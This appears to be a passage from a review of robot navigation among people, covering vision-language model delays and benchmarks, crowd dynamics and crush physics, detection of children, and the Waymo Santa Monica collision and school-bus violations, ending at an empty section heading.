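Cai and colleagues report that vision-language models can take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, while a robot among people needs to update its movements about ten times a second. In Liao and colleagues' corridor trials, the model GPT5.4-Nano took 4 s on average. In that time, the robot would travel 4 m at its top speed of 1 m/s, and a person approaching at 1.2 m/s would cover 4.8 m. If they were 8.8 m apart when the camera took the picture, they would meet just as the answer arrived.

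A smaller model reduces the delay. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose paths well but too slowly, so they trained a faster model, with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4o's choices for 4,851 images from SCAND's recordings of remote-controlled robots. The smaller model can reproduce GPT-4o's mistakes as well as its good choices, and it still ran on a server rather than on the robot. Guo and colleagues' system produced more than five updates a second, but it also ran on a server.

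The robot can also keep moving safely while it waits for the model. Fang and colleagues' planner continually finds new paths and takes the one closest to the model's last choice, while a fast controller avoids people. In Liao and colleagues' system, a newly detected object gets a score of 3 until the model has assessed it. As a separate check, the robot reacts at once if its laser scanner detects something not yet identified in the strip of floor it will cover in the next 1.5 s. This happened about 20 times an hour in the corridor trials.

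Liao and colleagues tested the effect of delay by replaying SCAND recordings and delaying the model's answers. With a 4 s delay, the planned paths kept 82% of the improvement from the model's scores. The test is lenient because the recorded robot followed its operator's route regardless of what the planner chose, so a late answer could never leave it in the wrong place.

### Sixty scenes from a campus

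Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested whether models understand such scenes in the first place. They picked 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, each 2.5 s long and with between one and 13 people. Tracking software marked people with numbered circles, both on the camera images and on a view from above. The 4,968 multiple-choice questions covered three subjects:

- where people and the robot's goal were
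- how people and the robot moved
- how they affected each other, for instance whether the robot was avoiding, following, overtaking, yielding to or not considering a given person

The researchers recruited 153 people in the United States and collected at least five sets of answers for each scene. They scored each of a model's answers by the share of people who chose it. If three of five people chose "avoiding" and the model did too, it scored 0.6 on that question.

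Always giving the most popular human answer scored only 0.74, because people often disagreed. A set of simple geometric rules scored 0.64, the best model (OpenAI's o4-mini) 0.62 and the average participant 0.60. The model therefore matched people's answers slightly more often than they matched one another's. The rules use two lines, one from the robot to its goal and one along the person's path. If the lines cross, the answer is that the robot is avoiding the person.

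Such a crude rule probably works because most people in these scenes had little effect on the robot. Munje and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if no human had given it. In 84% of cases, o4-mini answered that the robot was "not considering" the person, and at least one participant nearly always agreed. More specific answers were much less reliable.

| Model | Agreement with people | Failures, all questions | Failures when answering "yielding" | Failures when answering "overtaking" |
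|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 6.4% | 57% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 15.0% | 67% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 9.0% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 23.6% | 85% | 80% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.46 | 33.8% | never chosen | never chosen |

The last two columns are based on few cases. Gemini 2.0 chose "overtaking" only about twice, and o4-mini chose "yielding" little more than a dozen times. Some failures may also be reasonable answers that the small group of participants did not give. If one viewer in ten would call a movement "yielding", there is a 59% chance that none of five viewers will. The participants also did not know what the robot's operator had intended. These doubts matter less for spatial mistakes, such as not recognising that a person was on the robot's left.

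Mistakes about position and movement also seem to cause mistakes about social situations. When Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most popular human answers about position and movement, its agreement with people on what the robot was doing in relation to a person rose from 0.51 to 0.60. In another test, models had to pick the point that the human operator had steered towards. o4-mini picked it 36% of the time from the images alone, 39% when also given its own answers about the scene, and 46% when given people's answers instead. A model's own description of a scene may therefore be too inaccurate to help it much.

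These models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistakes. Newer work has trained small models specifically for the task. *E-SocialNav* (2026) reports that one such model, trained on only 265 images, matched human annotations more closely than Claude or GPT-4o. But the paper warns that annotators tend to be cautious, so a model that copies them may give way more than it needs to.

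### Trials on robots in 2026

Fang and colleagues drove a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, through four staged scenes: a worker on a ladder, two people talking as they walked, someone taking a photograph, and a queue. They ran each system three times per scene and measured how long the robot spent in areas it should have avoided, such as a 1.8 m square around the ladder.

Fang and colleagues' system never entered these areas. ViNT, a navigation network that does not use a language model, spent an average of 12.3 s in the ladder zone. GSON spent 8.3 s there, because it uses its vision-language model only to identify groups and the worker was alone. VLM-Social-Nav did almost as well as theirs around the ladder, but in the walking scene it stopped and turned on the spot in front of a pedestrian. In the queue scene it kept turning right until it got stuck at an obstacle.

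VLM-Social-Nav considers only the robot's next movement. When Fang and colleagues showed their own model just the first 1.2 m of each path, its choices matched VLM-Social-Nav's in 33 of 37 cases, so showing the model where each path led was an important part of their method. Some of the robot's politeness also came from conventional forecasting, before the model chose a path. In a separate test, 39% of the planner's candidate paths cut through a group when it made no forecast, compared with 9% when it forecast 2.4 s ahead.

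The people in these scenes followed instructions about where to stand or walk, and the researchers had decided in advance what the robot should do. Liao and colleagues tested their system among ordinary passers-by in a busy 150 m campus corridor next to a car park. They ran each method six times. A supervisor paused the robot when it was about to hit something or enter the car park.

| Method | Pauses to prevent a collision | Pauses at the car park | Average time |
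|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues' cost map | 0 | 0 | 278 s |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 2 | 0 | 392 s |
| Social force model | 3 | 13 | 352 s |
| Following people | 6 | 7 | 322 s |
| Fang and colleagues' path selection | 10 | 11 | 518 s |
| CityWalker | 15 | 9 | 403 s |

This is better evidence than question answering, but six runs without a pause are not many. A system that needed a pause in one run out of four would still have an 18% chance of completing six without any. The comparison also puts path selection at a disadvantage, because Liao and colleagues ran it with GPT5.4-Nano, which had a 4 s delay, instead of the faster model that Fang and colleagues had trained for the task. Path selection's 21 pauses may therefore be due more to slow answers than to poor choices.

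On the replayed SCAND recordings, paths planned with the model's scores differed from the human operator's by 0.55 m on average, compared with 1.12 m when every object received the default score of 3. Because the default gives a distant bench the same score as an approaching cyclist, a simple rule that ignored distant objects might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the comparison did not include one.

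### Social knowledge and spatial judgement

The ladder scene best shows why a robot needs broad knowledge. A robot that doesn't know people can fall off ladders has no reason to keep further from this worker than from anyone else standing by a wall. GSON queried its vision-language model only about groups, so it did not use that knowledge.

However, a robot that can interpret a scene may still not brake when it should. *DPed-VLN* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. NaVILA, which uses a vision-language model, hit somebody in 2% of episodes when the simulated people stood still and in 40% when they walked about. Its success rate in reaching the goal fell only from 23.0% to 21.6%, so it followed directions about as well when people were moving.

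This problem is not limited to language models. Dai and colleagues' own smaller network, trained among moving people, went from 1% to 42%. They also trained a network only among frozen people and tested it among moving ones. It hit somebody in 31.9% of episodes with ordinary directions and in 32.4% when the directions also described the pedestrians, so the descriptions did not make up for its lack of practice around moving people.

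*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared nine navigation models on simulated pavements. The largest, InternVLA, has 7 billion parameters and includes a vision-language model. OpenPilot has only 8 million, but its developers trained it on 1,000 hours of pavement driving.

| Situation | InternVLA | OpenPilot | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 20.0% | 81.8% | 38.5% |
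| People in conversation | 12.8% | 48.2% | 17.2% |
| Queue | 6.0% | 35.0% | 12.3% |
| Pedestrian signals "stop" | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.7% |

InternVLA's 6% success rate with queues partly reflects poor navigation in general, since it completed only a fifth of the runs with no pedestrians. It may have recognised the queue but been unable to steer round it. But OpenPilot's results show that experience on pavements can help more than a large model's general knowledge, even in situations that seem to call for social understanding.

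Liu and colleagues also trained FlowPilot, another of the nine, on simulated examples of the "stop" gesture. Its success rate rose from 0% to 49% in simulation and to 50% in a small real-world test. Engineers can therefore teach a robot a particular gesture without a language model, once they know it matters. A vision-language model is more useful in situations that nobody thought to include in the training data.

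The evidence so far favours using the model to interpret the scene and leaving distances and timing to sensors and a fast controller. Cai and colleagues also consider such hybrids among the most practical designs. Hybrids still depend on the images the model receives. Fang and colleagues' model receives only the current camera image, so it may direct the robot into the part of a long queue that is out of view.

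## What do dense crowds do that models of single walkers miss?

People choose nearly every step they take in an uncrowded hall, but in a packed square the people around them determine much of where they go. Physicists have measured how this change happens as crowd density, the number of people per square metre, rises. The change limits what a robot can infer about people's intentions from how they move.

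### Walking as a sum of forces

Many simulators move their pedestrians with the social force model, which comes from *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995). It adds up everything that might make a walker speed up, slow down or turn:

acceleration = (v₀·e − v)/τ + Σ f_people + Σ f_walls + Σ f_attractions + noise

- The first term pulls the walker towards their goal. Here e is the direction of the goal, v₀ is the speed the person would like to walk at, and v is their current velocity. The time τ, 0.5 s in the simulations, sets how quickly they return to the velocity they want.
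- f_people pushes the walker away from each other person and weakens exponentially with distance. The model measures this distance with an ellipse that stretches ahead of the other person, who needs room for their next steps.
- f_walls pushes the walker away from walls and obstacles.
- f_attractions draws the walker towards friends, street artists or shop windows, and fades as their interest does.
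- The noise covers chance variation, such as which side someone picks when both are equally good.

People and objects outside a 200° field of view have half the usual effect. All of these forces represent a person's motivation to move in a certain way, not physical pushes.

With Helbing and Molnár's values, someone standing still who wants to walk at 1.34 m/s accelerates toward their goal at 1.34 / 0.5 = 2.68 m/s². A stranger 1 m away repels them with (2.1 / 0.3) × exp(−1 / 0.3) = 0.25 m/s², less than a tenth as much. At half a metre the repulsion is 1.3 m/s², about half the acceleration toward the goal.

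A robot could in principle run the model backwards, subtracting the repulsions from a person's acceleration to estimate the velocity they want. An error of 1 m/s² in the total repulsion would change that estimate by τ × 1 m/s² = 0.5 m/s, more than a third of normal walking speed. An error that large is unlikely with one stranger a metre away, because the repulsion is so weak, but could easily happen with neighbours half a metre away on several sides.

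### Time to collision

Two people can be close together without either needing to react. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, therefore asked whether avoidance depends on distance or on time to collision, the time until two people would collide if both kept their current velocity.

The study used 1,146 outdoor tracks from four of the five ETH and UCY scenes, and 354 tracks of people squeezing through bottlenecks in a laboratory. For each distance, it compared how often pairs of people were that far apart with how often they would have been if they had ignored each other. It estimated the second figure by scrambling the times, which paired people who had never been there at the same time.

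At the same distance, pairs who were approaching each other quickly were much rarer than pairs with similar velocities, so distance alone could not explain how people behaved. When Karamouzas and colleagues sorted the pairs by time to collision instead, the difference disappeared. The strength of avoidance, which they call an interaction energy, followed

E(t) = (k / t²) · exp(−t / t₀)

where t is the time to collision, t₀ is about 3 s, and k sets the units.

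Suppose there are two pairs of people, and in each pair the two people's centres are 3 m apart. Karamouzas and colleagues treated each person as a disc 0.2 m wide, the narrowest someone can make themselves by turning sideways, so the people in each pair are 2.8 m from touching.

| Pair | Closing speed | Time to collision | Interaction energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking towards each other, both at 1.4 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 1 s | 0.72k |
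| One at 1.4 m/s behind another at 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 4 s | 0.016k |

The energy is more than 40 times as high for the first pair, although a rule based only on distance would treat the two pairs alike. In the outdoor recordings, people showed no measurable reaction when a collision was more than 2.4 s away, so the second pair would probably not have reacted yet.

If the people in the first pair swerve, they are probably avoiding each other, so a robot shouldn't take the swerve as a clue to where they are going.

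Cordes, Schadschneider and Nicolas (2023), in *Dimensionless Numbers Reveal Distinct Regimes*, found that time to collision describes how people arrange themselves in sparse crowds, but distance works better in a dense crowd that is standing and waiting. In their simulations, walkers who responded only to time to collision did not spread out in a waiting crowd, because nobody was about to collide, while those who responded only to distance bumped into one another when two sparse streams crossed.

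### How crowding slows people down

*The Fundamental Diagram of Pedestrian Movement Revisited* (Seyfried, Steffen and colleagues, 2005) measured how speed depends on density by having students and staff walk in single file round a 17.3 m loop. People walking alone averaged 1.24 m/s. The average fell to 0.90 m/s with 15 people in the loop, 0.35 m/s with 25, and 0.17 m/s with 34.

Each person needed 0.36 m of path, plus 1.06 m for every metre per second of speed. Someone walking at 1.24 m/s therefore needs about 1.7 m, while someone shuffling at 0.17 m/s needs just over half a metre.

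People's speeds also varied less in the crowd. The standard deviation was 0.15 m/s when they walked alone but 0.05 m/s with 15 people in the loop, where nobody could overtake. A robot watching that loop could learn little about who was in a hurry.

For people walking on open floor, Seyfried and colleagues describe four ranges, based on an earlier review by Weidmann of 25 studies:

| People per square metre | What happens |
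|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | People mostly walk at their own speed and can overtake |
| 0.7 to 2.3 | Overtaking becomes difficult and speed falls almost linearly |
| 2.3 to 4.7 | People can hardly avoid touching, and speed falls more slowly |
| Above 4.7 | Speed falls rapidly |

### Lanes, and when they break down

When two streams of people meet head-on, they usually sort themselves into lanes without anyone planning it. In Helbing and Molnár's simulation of people walking in both directions along a 10 m wide walkway, about four lanes formed at densities as low as 0.3 people per square metre. People who step aside for someone coming the other way tend to end up behind someone going their own way, where they have less need to dodge.

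Lanes can persist in dense crowds. Simulations often predict that two-way traffic will jam completely at some density, but *Quantitative analysis of pedestrian counterflow in a cellular automaton model* (2012) found no empirical evidence of this, and cites experiments that put any such limit above 3.5 people per square metre. However, *Traffic Instabilities in Self-Organized Pedestrian Crowds* (2012), which observed people in a ring-shaped corridor, reports that differences between individuals reduce the benefit of lanes.

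Lanes also depend on people walking in nearly opposite directions. In *Order–disorder transition in multidirectional crowds*, Bacik, Sobota and colleagues (2025) modelled people as hard discs that walk straight towards their goals and sidestep when they meet. They calculated whether a small excess of people going one way in a strip of floor would grow or fade. The excess grew into a lane only if the directions within each of the two opposing streams had a standard deviation below about 13°.

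They tested this prediction in a gymnasium with two groups, of 83 and 70 people. The participants crossed an area 8 m long and 6 m wide, with five gates at each end. Each person had a card listing which gates to use, and did not know that the researchers were varying the spread of directions. They ran nine trials at each of five levels of spread.

To measure order, Bacik and colleagues divided the floor into strips about 0.6 m wide and compared the number of people going each way in each strip. A strip with nine people going one way and one going the other scores ((9 − 1) / 10)² = 0.64, while an even split scores 0. They then subtracted the score expected from random directions.

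The order disappeared at a standard deviation of about 16°, close to the prediction. Over the 8 m crossing, a person walking at an angle of 16° moves 2.3 m sideways, or about two gates. People walked about 30% more slowly in the disordered crowds than in lanes. The disordered crowds were slightly denser, but local density rarely exceeded 0.4 people per square metre, so crowding alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

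Lanes make a person's next few seconds easier for a robot to predict, but they can hide where that person will eventually go. Someone who needs an exit on the left may stay behind the person in front until the lane ends. On a plaza where people head in many directions, the robot can't count on lanes.

Neural networks that forecast individual paths may not reproduce such patterns. Korbmacher and Tordeux noted in *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods* (2021) that researchers used these networks mainly at low densities, and that nobody had yet shown the networks could reproduce the collective behaviour of crowds. The data-driven model in *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach* (2026) has since produced lanes almost as orderly as those in controlled experiments.

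### Stop-and-go waves and crowd turbulence

At higher densities, crowds can move in ways that nobody in them intends. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen analysed video of pilgrims approaching the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca on 12 January 2006, the day of a fatal crush. Their software extracted more than 30 million positions and velocities from 45 minutes of footage covering a 20 m by 14 m area.

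The crowd moved smoothly until about 11:53, when stop-and-go waves began. People repeatedly stopped and started, and the stoppages travelled backwards through the crowd. Helbing and colleagues link the start of the waves to the flow out of the area falling below 0.8 people per second per metre of width at high density. They do not give a single density at which waves begin.

At 12:19 the movement changed again, to "crowd turbulence". People were packed so tightly that the crowd carried them in random directions, sometimes backwards. Some fell, and those behind could not stop. Local densities exceeded 10 people per square metre. Above 6 people per square metre, the flow dropped to a third or less of its earlier level, so more people kept arriving than could leave.

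Density was an incomplete measure of the danger. Helbing and colleagues also calculated a "pressure", the density multiplied by the variance of people's velocities. Turbulence began when the pressure passed 0.02 per second squared, and the accident began when it peaked.

Even at these densities the crowd never stopped completely, so models in which everyone stops at some maximum density miss the most dangerous conditions.

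### Circling in a packed square

Dense crowds are hard to study safely, but one gathers every 6 July in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed it from nearby buildings in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025). More than 5,000 people fill a square about 50 m long and 20 m wide. In the hour before the ceremony, the average density rises slowly to almost 6 people per square metre, with up to 9 in places.

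Gu and colleagues measured density by detecting heads, and movement by tracking how patterns in the image shifted between frames. Once the average density passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in rough circles, taking about 18 s to go round. Clockwise and anticlockwise motion were equally common.

This rhythm depended on the size of the space, not on music or any signal. When security staff later split the crowd in two, each half circled faster. Across the different crowds, the period was roughly proportional to the width of the space. The crowd in the full square, which was 23 m across, took 18 s to circle, so a crowd confined to 10 m would take about 8 s.

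Gu and colleagues found the same circling in footage of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, at 8 ± 1 people per square metre. Twenty-one people died there, according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025). Gu and colleagues argue that the crowd's movement was periodic, though earlier researchers had called it turbulent. Periodic movement might allow a warning, because the circling can be detected while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. The Duisburg finding does not establish whether the Jamarat crowd's movement was also periodic.

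Their model describes the crowd as a whole rather than as individuals, using its average velocity, the force people's feet exert on the ground, and the resistance of the walls. The force tends to line up with the velocity, but another term in the model turns it away. The velocity follows the force, so both keep rotating. The model reproduces the observed rhythm, but the physical cause of the turning is still unclear. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) proposes a different mechanism, in which a weak link between people's legs and upper bodies is enough to make a simulated crowd circle with a period of about 12 s.

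### Why intention becomes harder to see

A robot can infer people's goals from their movement only if people with different goals move differently. In a sparse crowd they usually do, and a model can account for most of the exceptions because people avoid one another in regular ways. From about 2.3 people per square metre, contact is hard to avoid. Above about 4, the crowd can carry someone along regardless of what they want to do.

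In the extreme case of the Pamplona crowd, most people were waiting for a ceremony, not trying to get anywhere, yet they moved in a definite direction at every moment. That direction turned full circle every 18 s, or 20° a second. It would turn 96° over the 4.8 s of a standard forecast, so a straight-line prediction would end up pointing the wrong way. A robot inferring destinations from these movements could pick each exit in turn as the likely one.

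Lowering the rationality coefficient β makes the robot expect people to follow their goals less closely, but this only partly solves the problem. In the earlier two-door example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 would reduce the robot's belief in door A after one step towards it from 0.69 to 0.52. However, the calculation treats each step as separate evidence. In a moving crowd, one push can carry a person the same way for several seconds, and the robot would count that push as new evidence at every step.

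These conclusions about inference follow from how crowds move, but none of the crowd studies tested how accurately an observer could tell people's goals at different densities. People may still look or turn their heads towards where they want to go while the crowd carries them elsewhere, which could help a robot infer their goals if it can see their faces.

### How robots repel and attract passers-by

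Crowd models mostly describe how people respond to one another, but people may respond differently to a robot. To find out how, researchers at the University of Bonn collected the Pedestrian-Robot Interaction dataset. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2026) uses it to extend the social force model. An earlier version of the work, *Pedestrians and Robots* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025), describes 18,669 tracks from 142 hours of overhead video at a path crossing and a university square. No robot was present for 15,461 of these tracks, a parked robot was present for 2,948, and a moving, remote-controlled robot was present for 260.

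People counted as attracted to the robot if they came within 3 m of it while heading towards it, as avoiding it if they turned away by more than a set amount, and as neutral otherwise.

| Robot | Attracted | Avoided it | Average distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSR, a service robot with an arm, parked | 4.4% | 27.2% | 3.05 m |
| MPO700, an industrial platform, parked | 1.6% | 34.0% | 3.26 m |
| Go1, a four-legged robot, parked | 7.8% | 26.4% | 3.24 m |
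| Go1, moving | 8.0% | 26.1% | 3.41 m |

In every case, about two-thirds of people neither avoided the robot nor were attracted to it, so a model in which everyone avoids robots would be wrong about most passers-by. The attraction figures are less certain. They could be too high, because someone whose normal route pointed at the robot could count as attracted. But Agrawal and colleagues also removed tracks with loops, which may have excluded people who walked round the robot to look at it.

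The neural social force model still adds up forces, but computes them with five small networks instead of formulas. The networks cover the pull of the goal, repulsion from obstacles, other people and the robot, and the pull of a person's own group. Each network learns from tracks that show the behaviour it covers. The sum of their outputs gives the person's change in velocity.

To simulate a neutral person, the model leaves out the force from the robot. To simulate a person attracted to the robot, it makes the robot their temporary destination, then restores the original one. For people who avoid robots, it uses the strongest repulsion found for any of the three robots, so the simulated people may react too strongly to the less intimidating robots. Agrawal and colleagues report that the model predicts people's paths near robots more accurately than the original social force model.

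However, the places they recorded were nearly empty. They tracked about 130 people an hour. At the average speed of 1.51 m/s, a person takes about 33 s to walk 50 m, so on average only one or two people were in view. Even at the smaller site, which covered 1,000 m², the average density was only about 0.001 people per square metre, though busy periods must have been denser. Their simulator holds up to ten people in a 15 m square, or about 0.04 per square metre.

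### Where the robot evidence stops

Other robot studies took place in more crowded spaces, but the densities were still well below those at which crowds begin to carry people along. The densities for the three laboratory trials below are the number of people divided by the floor area.

| People per square metre | Setting | Robot present |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.001 | Bonn recordings, long-run average | For some tracks |
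| 0.09 | Michigan hallway, one person | Yes |
| 0.15 to 0.39 | Four of the five ETH and UCY scenes | No |
| 0.16 | Block-building study, two people | Yes |
| 0.19 | Laboratory trials of Social GAN, three people | Yes |
| Rarely above 0.4 | Lane experiment by Bacik and colleagues | No |
| Up to about 1, on an uncertain scale | Caltech cafeteria | Yes |
| 2.3 to 2.7 | Bottleneck experiments used by Karamouzas and colleagues | No |
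| 4.0 ± 0.5 | Start of circling in Pamplona | No |
| 8 ± 1 | Love Parade | No |
| Above 10 in places | Jamarat Bridge | No |

None of these robot studies tested a crowd in which people could not avoid touching one another, or one with stop-and-go waves, turbulence or collective circling. So they can't show whether a robot in such a crowd could infer anything useful about an individual's intention, or how the robot would affect the crowd.

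Stopping might not be safe either, because a stationary robot could block people behind it who cannot stop. At the Jamarat Bridge, people who had fallen became obstacles in this way.

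## Why do robots misjudge children?

A child in a half-empty shopping mall can be as hard for a robot to read as a person in a packed square, where the crowd carries people along and their movements reveal little about what they want. The robot's sensors may miss the child, or, on a road, a stopped car may hide the child until the last moment. Children also walk and cross roads differently from adults. Some want something that isn't on the robot's list of possible human goals, such as to see what happens when they stand in its way.

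Better forecasting could help robots predict how children move, but it can't help with a child the robot hasn't detected. It is also hard to tell how well existing forecasts work for children, because many of the trials described so far included only adults.

### Detectors miss children more often

In *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms*, Brandao (2019) labelled the people in a standard collection of photographs as children or adults, then compared how often detection software missed each group. All 24 leading methods he examined missed a larger share of children than of adults.

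Those methods are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues report that eight deep-learning detectors, tested on 8,311 street images, missed a 20% higher proportion of children than of adults.

Size probably explains part of the gap. A 1.1 m child 20 m from a camera looks as tall in the image as a 1.75 m adult 32 m away, so the detector has less detail to work with. A lack of children in the training images could also contribute. Small size becomes less of a problem as the robot gets closer, but a detector trained on few images of children may still miss a child nearby.

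Both tests used single images. A robotaxi combines several cameras with laser and radar sensors and sees the same person many times a second, so it should miss fewer children than these figures suggest, but the public can't check how many fewer. In 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked the robotaxi company Waymo how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, but the published copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answer.

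### How children walk and cross roads

After a robot detects a child, it still has to predict where the child will go. Sutherland, Olshen and colleagues measured the gait of 186 children aged one to seven for *The Development of Mature Gait* (1980). Young children take shorter, quicker steps than adults, and their steps lengthen as they grow. A predictor that uses leg positions, like the one Le and colleagues tested, could misread a child's stride if it was trained on data from adults.

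Children also time their crossings differently from adults. O'Neal, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Perception–Action Tuning Over Long Time Scales*, had children and adults cross one lane of virtual traffic on foot. Six-year-olds were hit in 8% of their crossings, eight-year-olds in 6%, ten-year-olds in 5% and twelve-year-olds in 2%. Fourteen-year-olds and adults had no collisions. The younger children were less precise at stepping out just after a car had passed, so they used up part of the gap before they started. The twelve-year-olds made up for this by choosing larger gaps.

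If a car predicts a child's crossing from adult behaviour, the child could therefore still be in front of the car when it predicted they would be past. A child who walks at 1.4 m/s and sets off half a second later than predicted will be 0.7 m behind their predicted position all the way across. The experiment used ordinary simulated cars, so children may time their crossings differently around a slow delivery robot.

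### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

The official accounts differ slightly on how she got into the road. According to NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026), she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately, had video from the school and the car. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026), describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one by the right rear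 door, on the side away from the Waymo car, went round to the front of it and crossed quickly behind the SUV ahead. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that police told reporters she crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard.

Waymo published its account five days later in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (Waymo, 2026). The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to its model of human driving, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

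On these accounts, the vehicles beside the car hid the girl until she was already stepping out. The car braked late because it could not see her sooner, not because it misjudged what she intended. Whether braking that late was enough to prevent a collision also depended on the car's speed.

Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 15.9 mph, because 17² − 6² = 253, which is about 15.9². If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just short of her. It hit her near its right headlight after she had crossed most of its path from the left, so a slower car might also have given her time to get clear.

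The car was driving legally, well below the 25 mph limit where the collision happened, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Slowing by another 2 mph might have prevented the collision.

Waymo's comparison with a human driver doesn't settle whether the car should have been going slower. If the modelled driver also starts at 17 mph, the comparison measures how quickly each one reacts. The car did well on that measure, losing far more speed before the impact than the modelled driver. But a person who saw a line of cars dropping children off might have slowed down before anyone stepped out. The safety researcher Koopman makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that calling a crash unavoidable can "ring hollow" when a careful driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings.

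In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model of a careful and competent driver, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. Waymo uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. For the Santa Monica collision, such a model would be most useful for estimating how fast that driver would have approached the queue.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", according to its notice, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians nearby. The regulator also planned to examine how the cars behave around schools, including whether they obey speed limits. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary report on 3 March.

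### School buses

A school bus with flashing red lights warns drivers that children may be crossing out of sight. Drivers have to stop whether or not a child is visible, so a self-driving car only has to recognise the bus and wait, without inferring what any particular child will do.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations in which Waymo's cars failed to wait for school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to the company's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded away its stop arm.

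Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025. But the NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after the update.

The school bus incidents are stronger evidence of too little caution than the Santa Monica collision. People can reasonably disagree about the right speed for a street full of stopped cars, as in Santa Monica, but the rule for school buses is clear. The cars had also usually detected the bus, since they slowed or stopped before driving on.

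### When a child wants to block the robot

A child can also be in plain view and still mislead a robot about what they want. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves left to get past a child, and the child moves the same way. This happens to adults by accident, so one match means little. Say that 5% of the children who approach the robot want to block it, and that they match its sidestep 90% of the time. The rest want to get past, and match it by accident 30% of the time. After three matches in a row, the probability that the child is blocking the robot on purpose is

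(0.05 × 0.9³) / (0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.59

After a fourth match, the probability is 81%. But if "get past the robot" is the only goal the robot considers, that goal's probability stays at 100% however often the child moves in front of the robot. A robot that relies on cooperative collision avoidance may then keep predicting that the child will make room.

Adding "block the robot" to the list of possible intentions fixes the inference, but the robot still needs a way to decide what to do next. If the child is playing, another sidestep continues the game.

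*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) measured how often such play became abusive. The researchers put a robot in a shopping mall in Osaka and analysed 185 interactions with children. They judged 19 abusive, for behaviour ranging from persistently blocking the robot to insulting, kicking or punching it. The abusive interactions lasted 238 seconds on average, compared with 40 seconds for the others. Parents were present in 21% of the abusive interactions and 55% of the rest.

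The team then fitted a formula for the probability of abuse, P:

logit P = 0.5935·n + 0.003218·t − 3.084

Here n is the number of other children present, t is the time in seconds since the interaction began, and logit P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). The formula gives these probabilities:

| Children around the robot | Time so far | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 0.048 |
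| 2 | 30 s | 0.084 |
| 4 | 60 s | 0.25 |
| 5 | 180 s | 0.47 |

The paper prints 0.048 as the result for two children after 30 s, but that is what the formula gives for one child alone.

In this formula, one extra child raises the probability of abuse as much as another 184 s with the robot. This may be because children encourage one another, but children in groups may also be more likely to be away from their parents, whose presence the formula leaves out. The exact weights are uncertain because the data included only 19 cases of abuse.

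The formula predicts trouble but doesn't identify what any child wants. To find out, researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine over 13 days in a mall, all of whom had seriously abused a robot, including by physical contact. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it. Most thought of the robot as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. So making a robot seem more like a person, or more aware of its surroundings, may not be enough to protect it.

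### Leaving before the trouble starts

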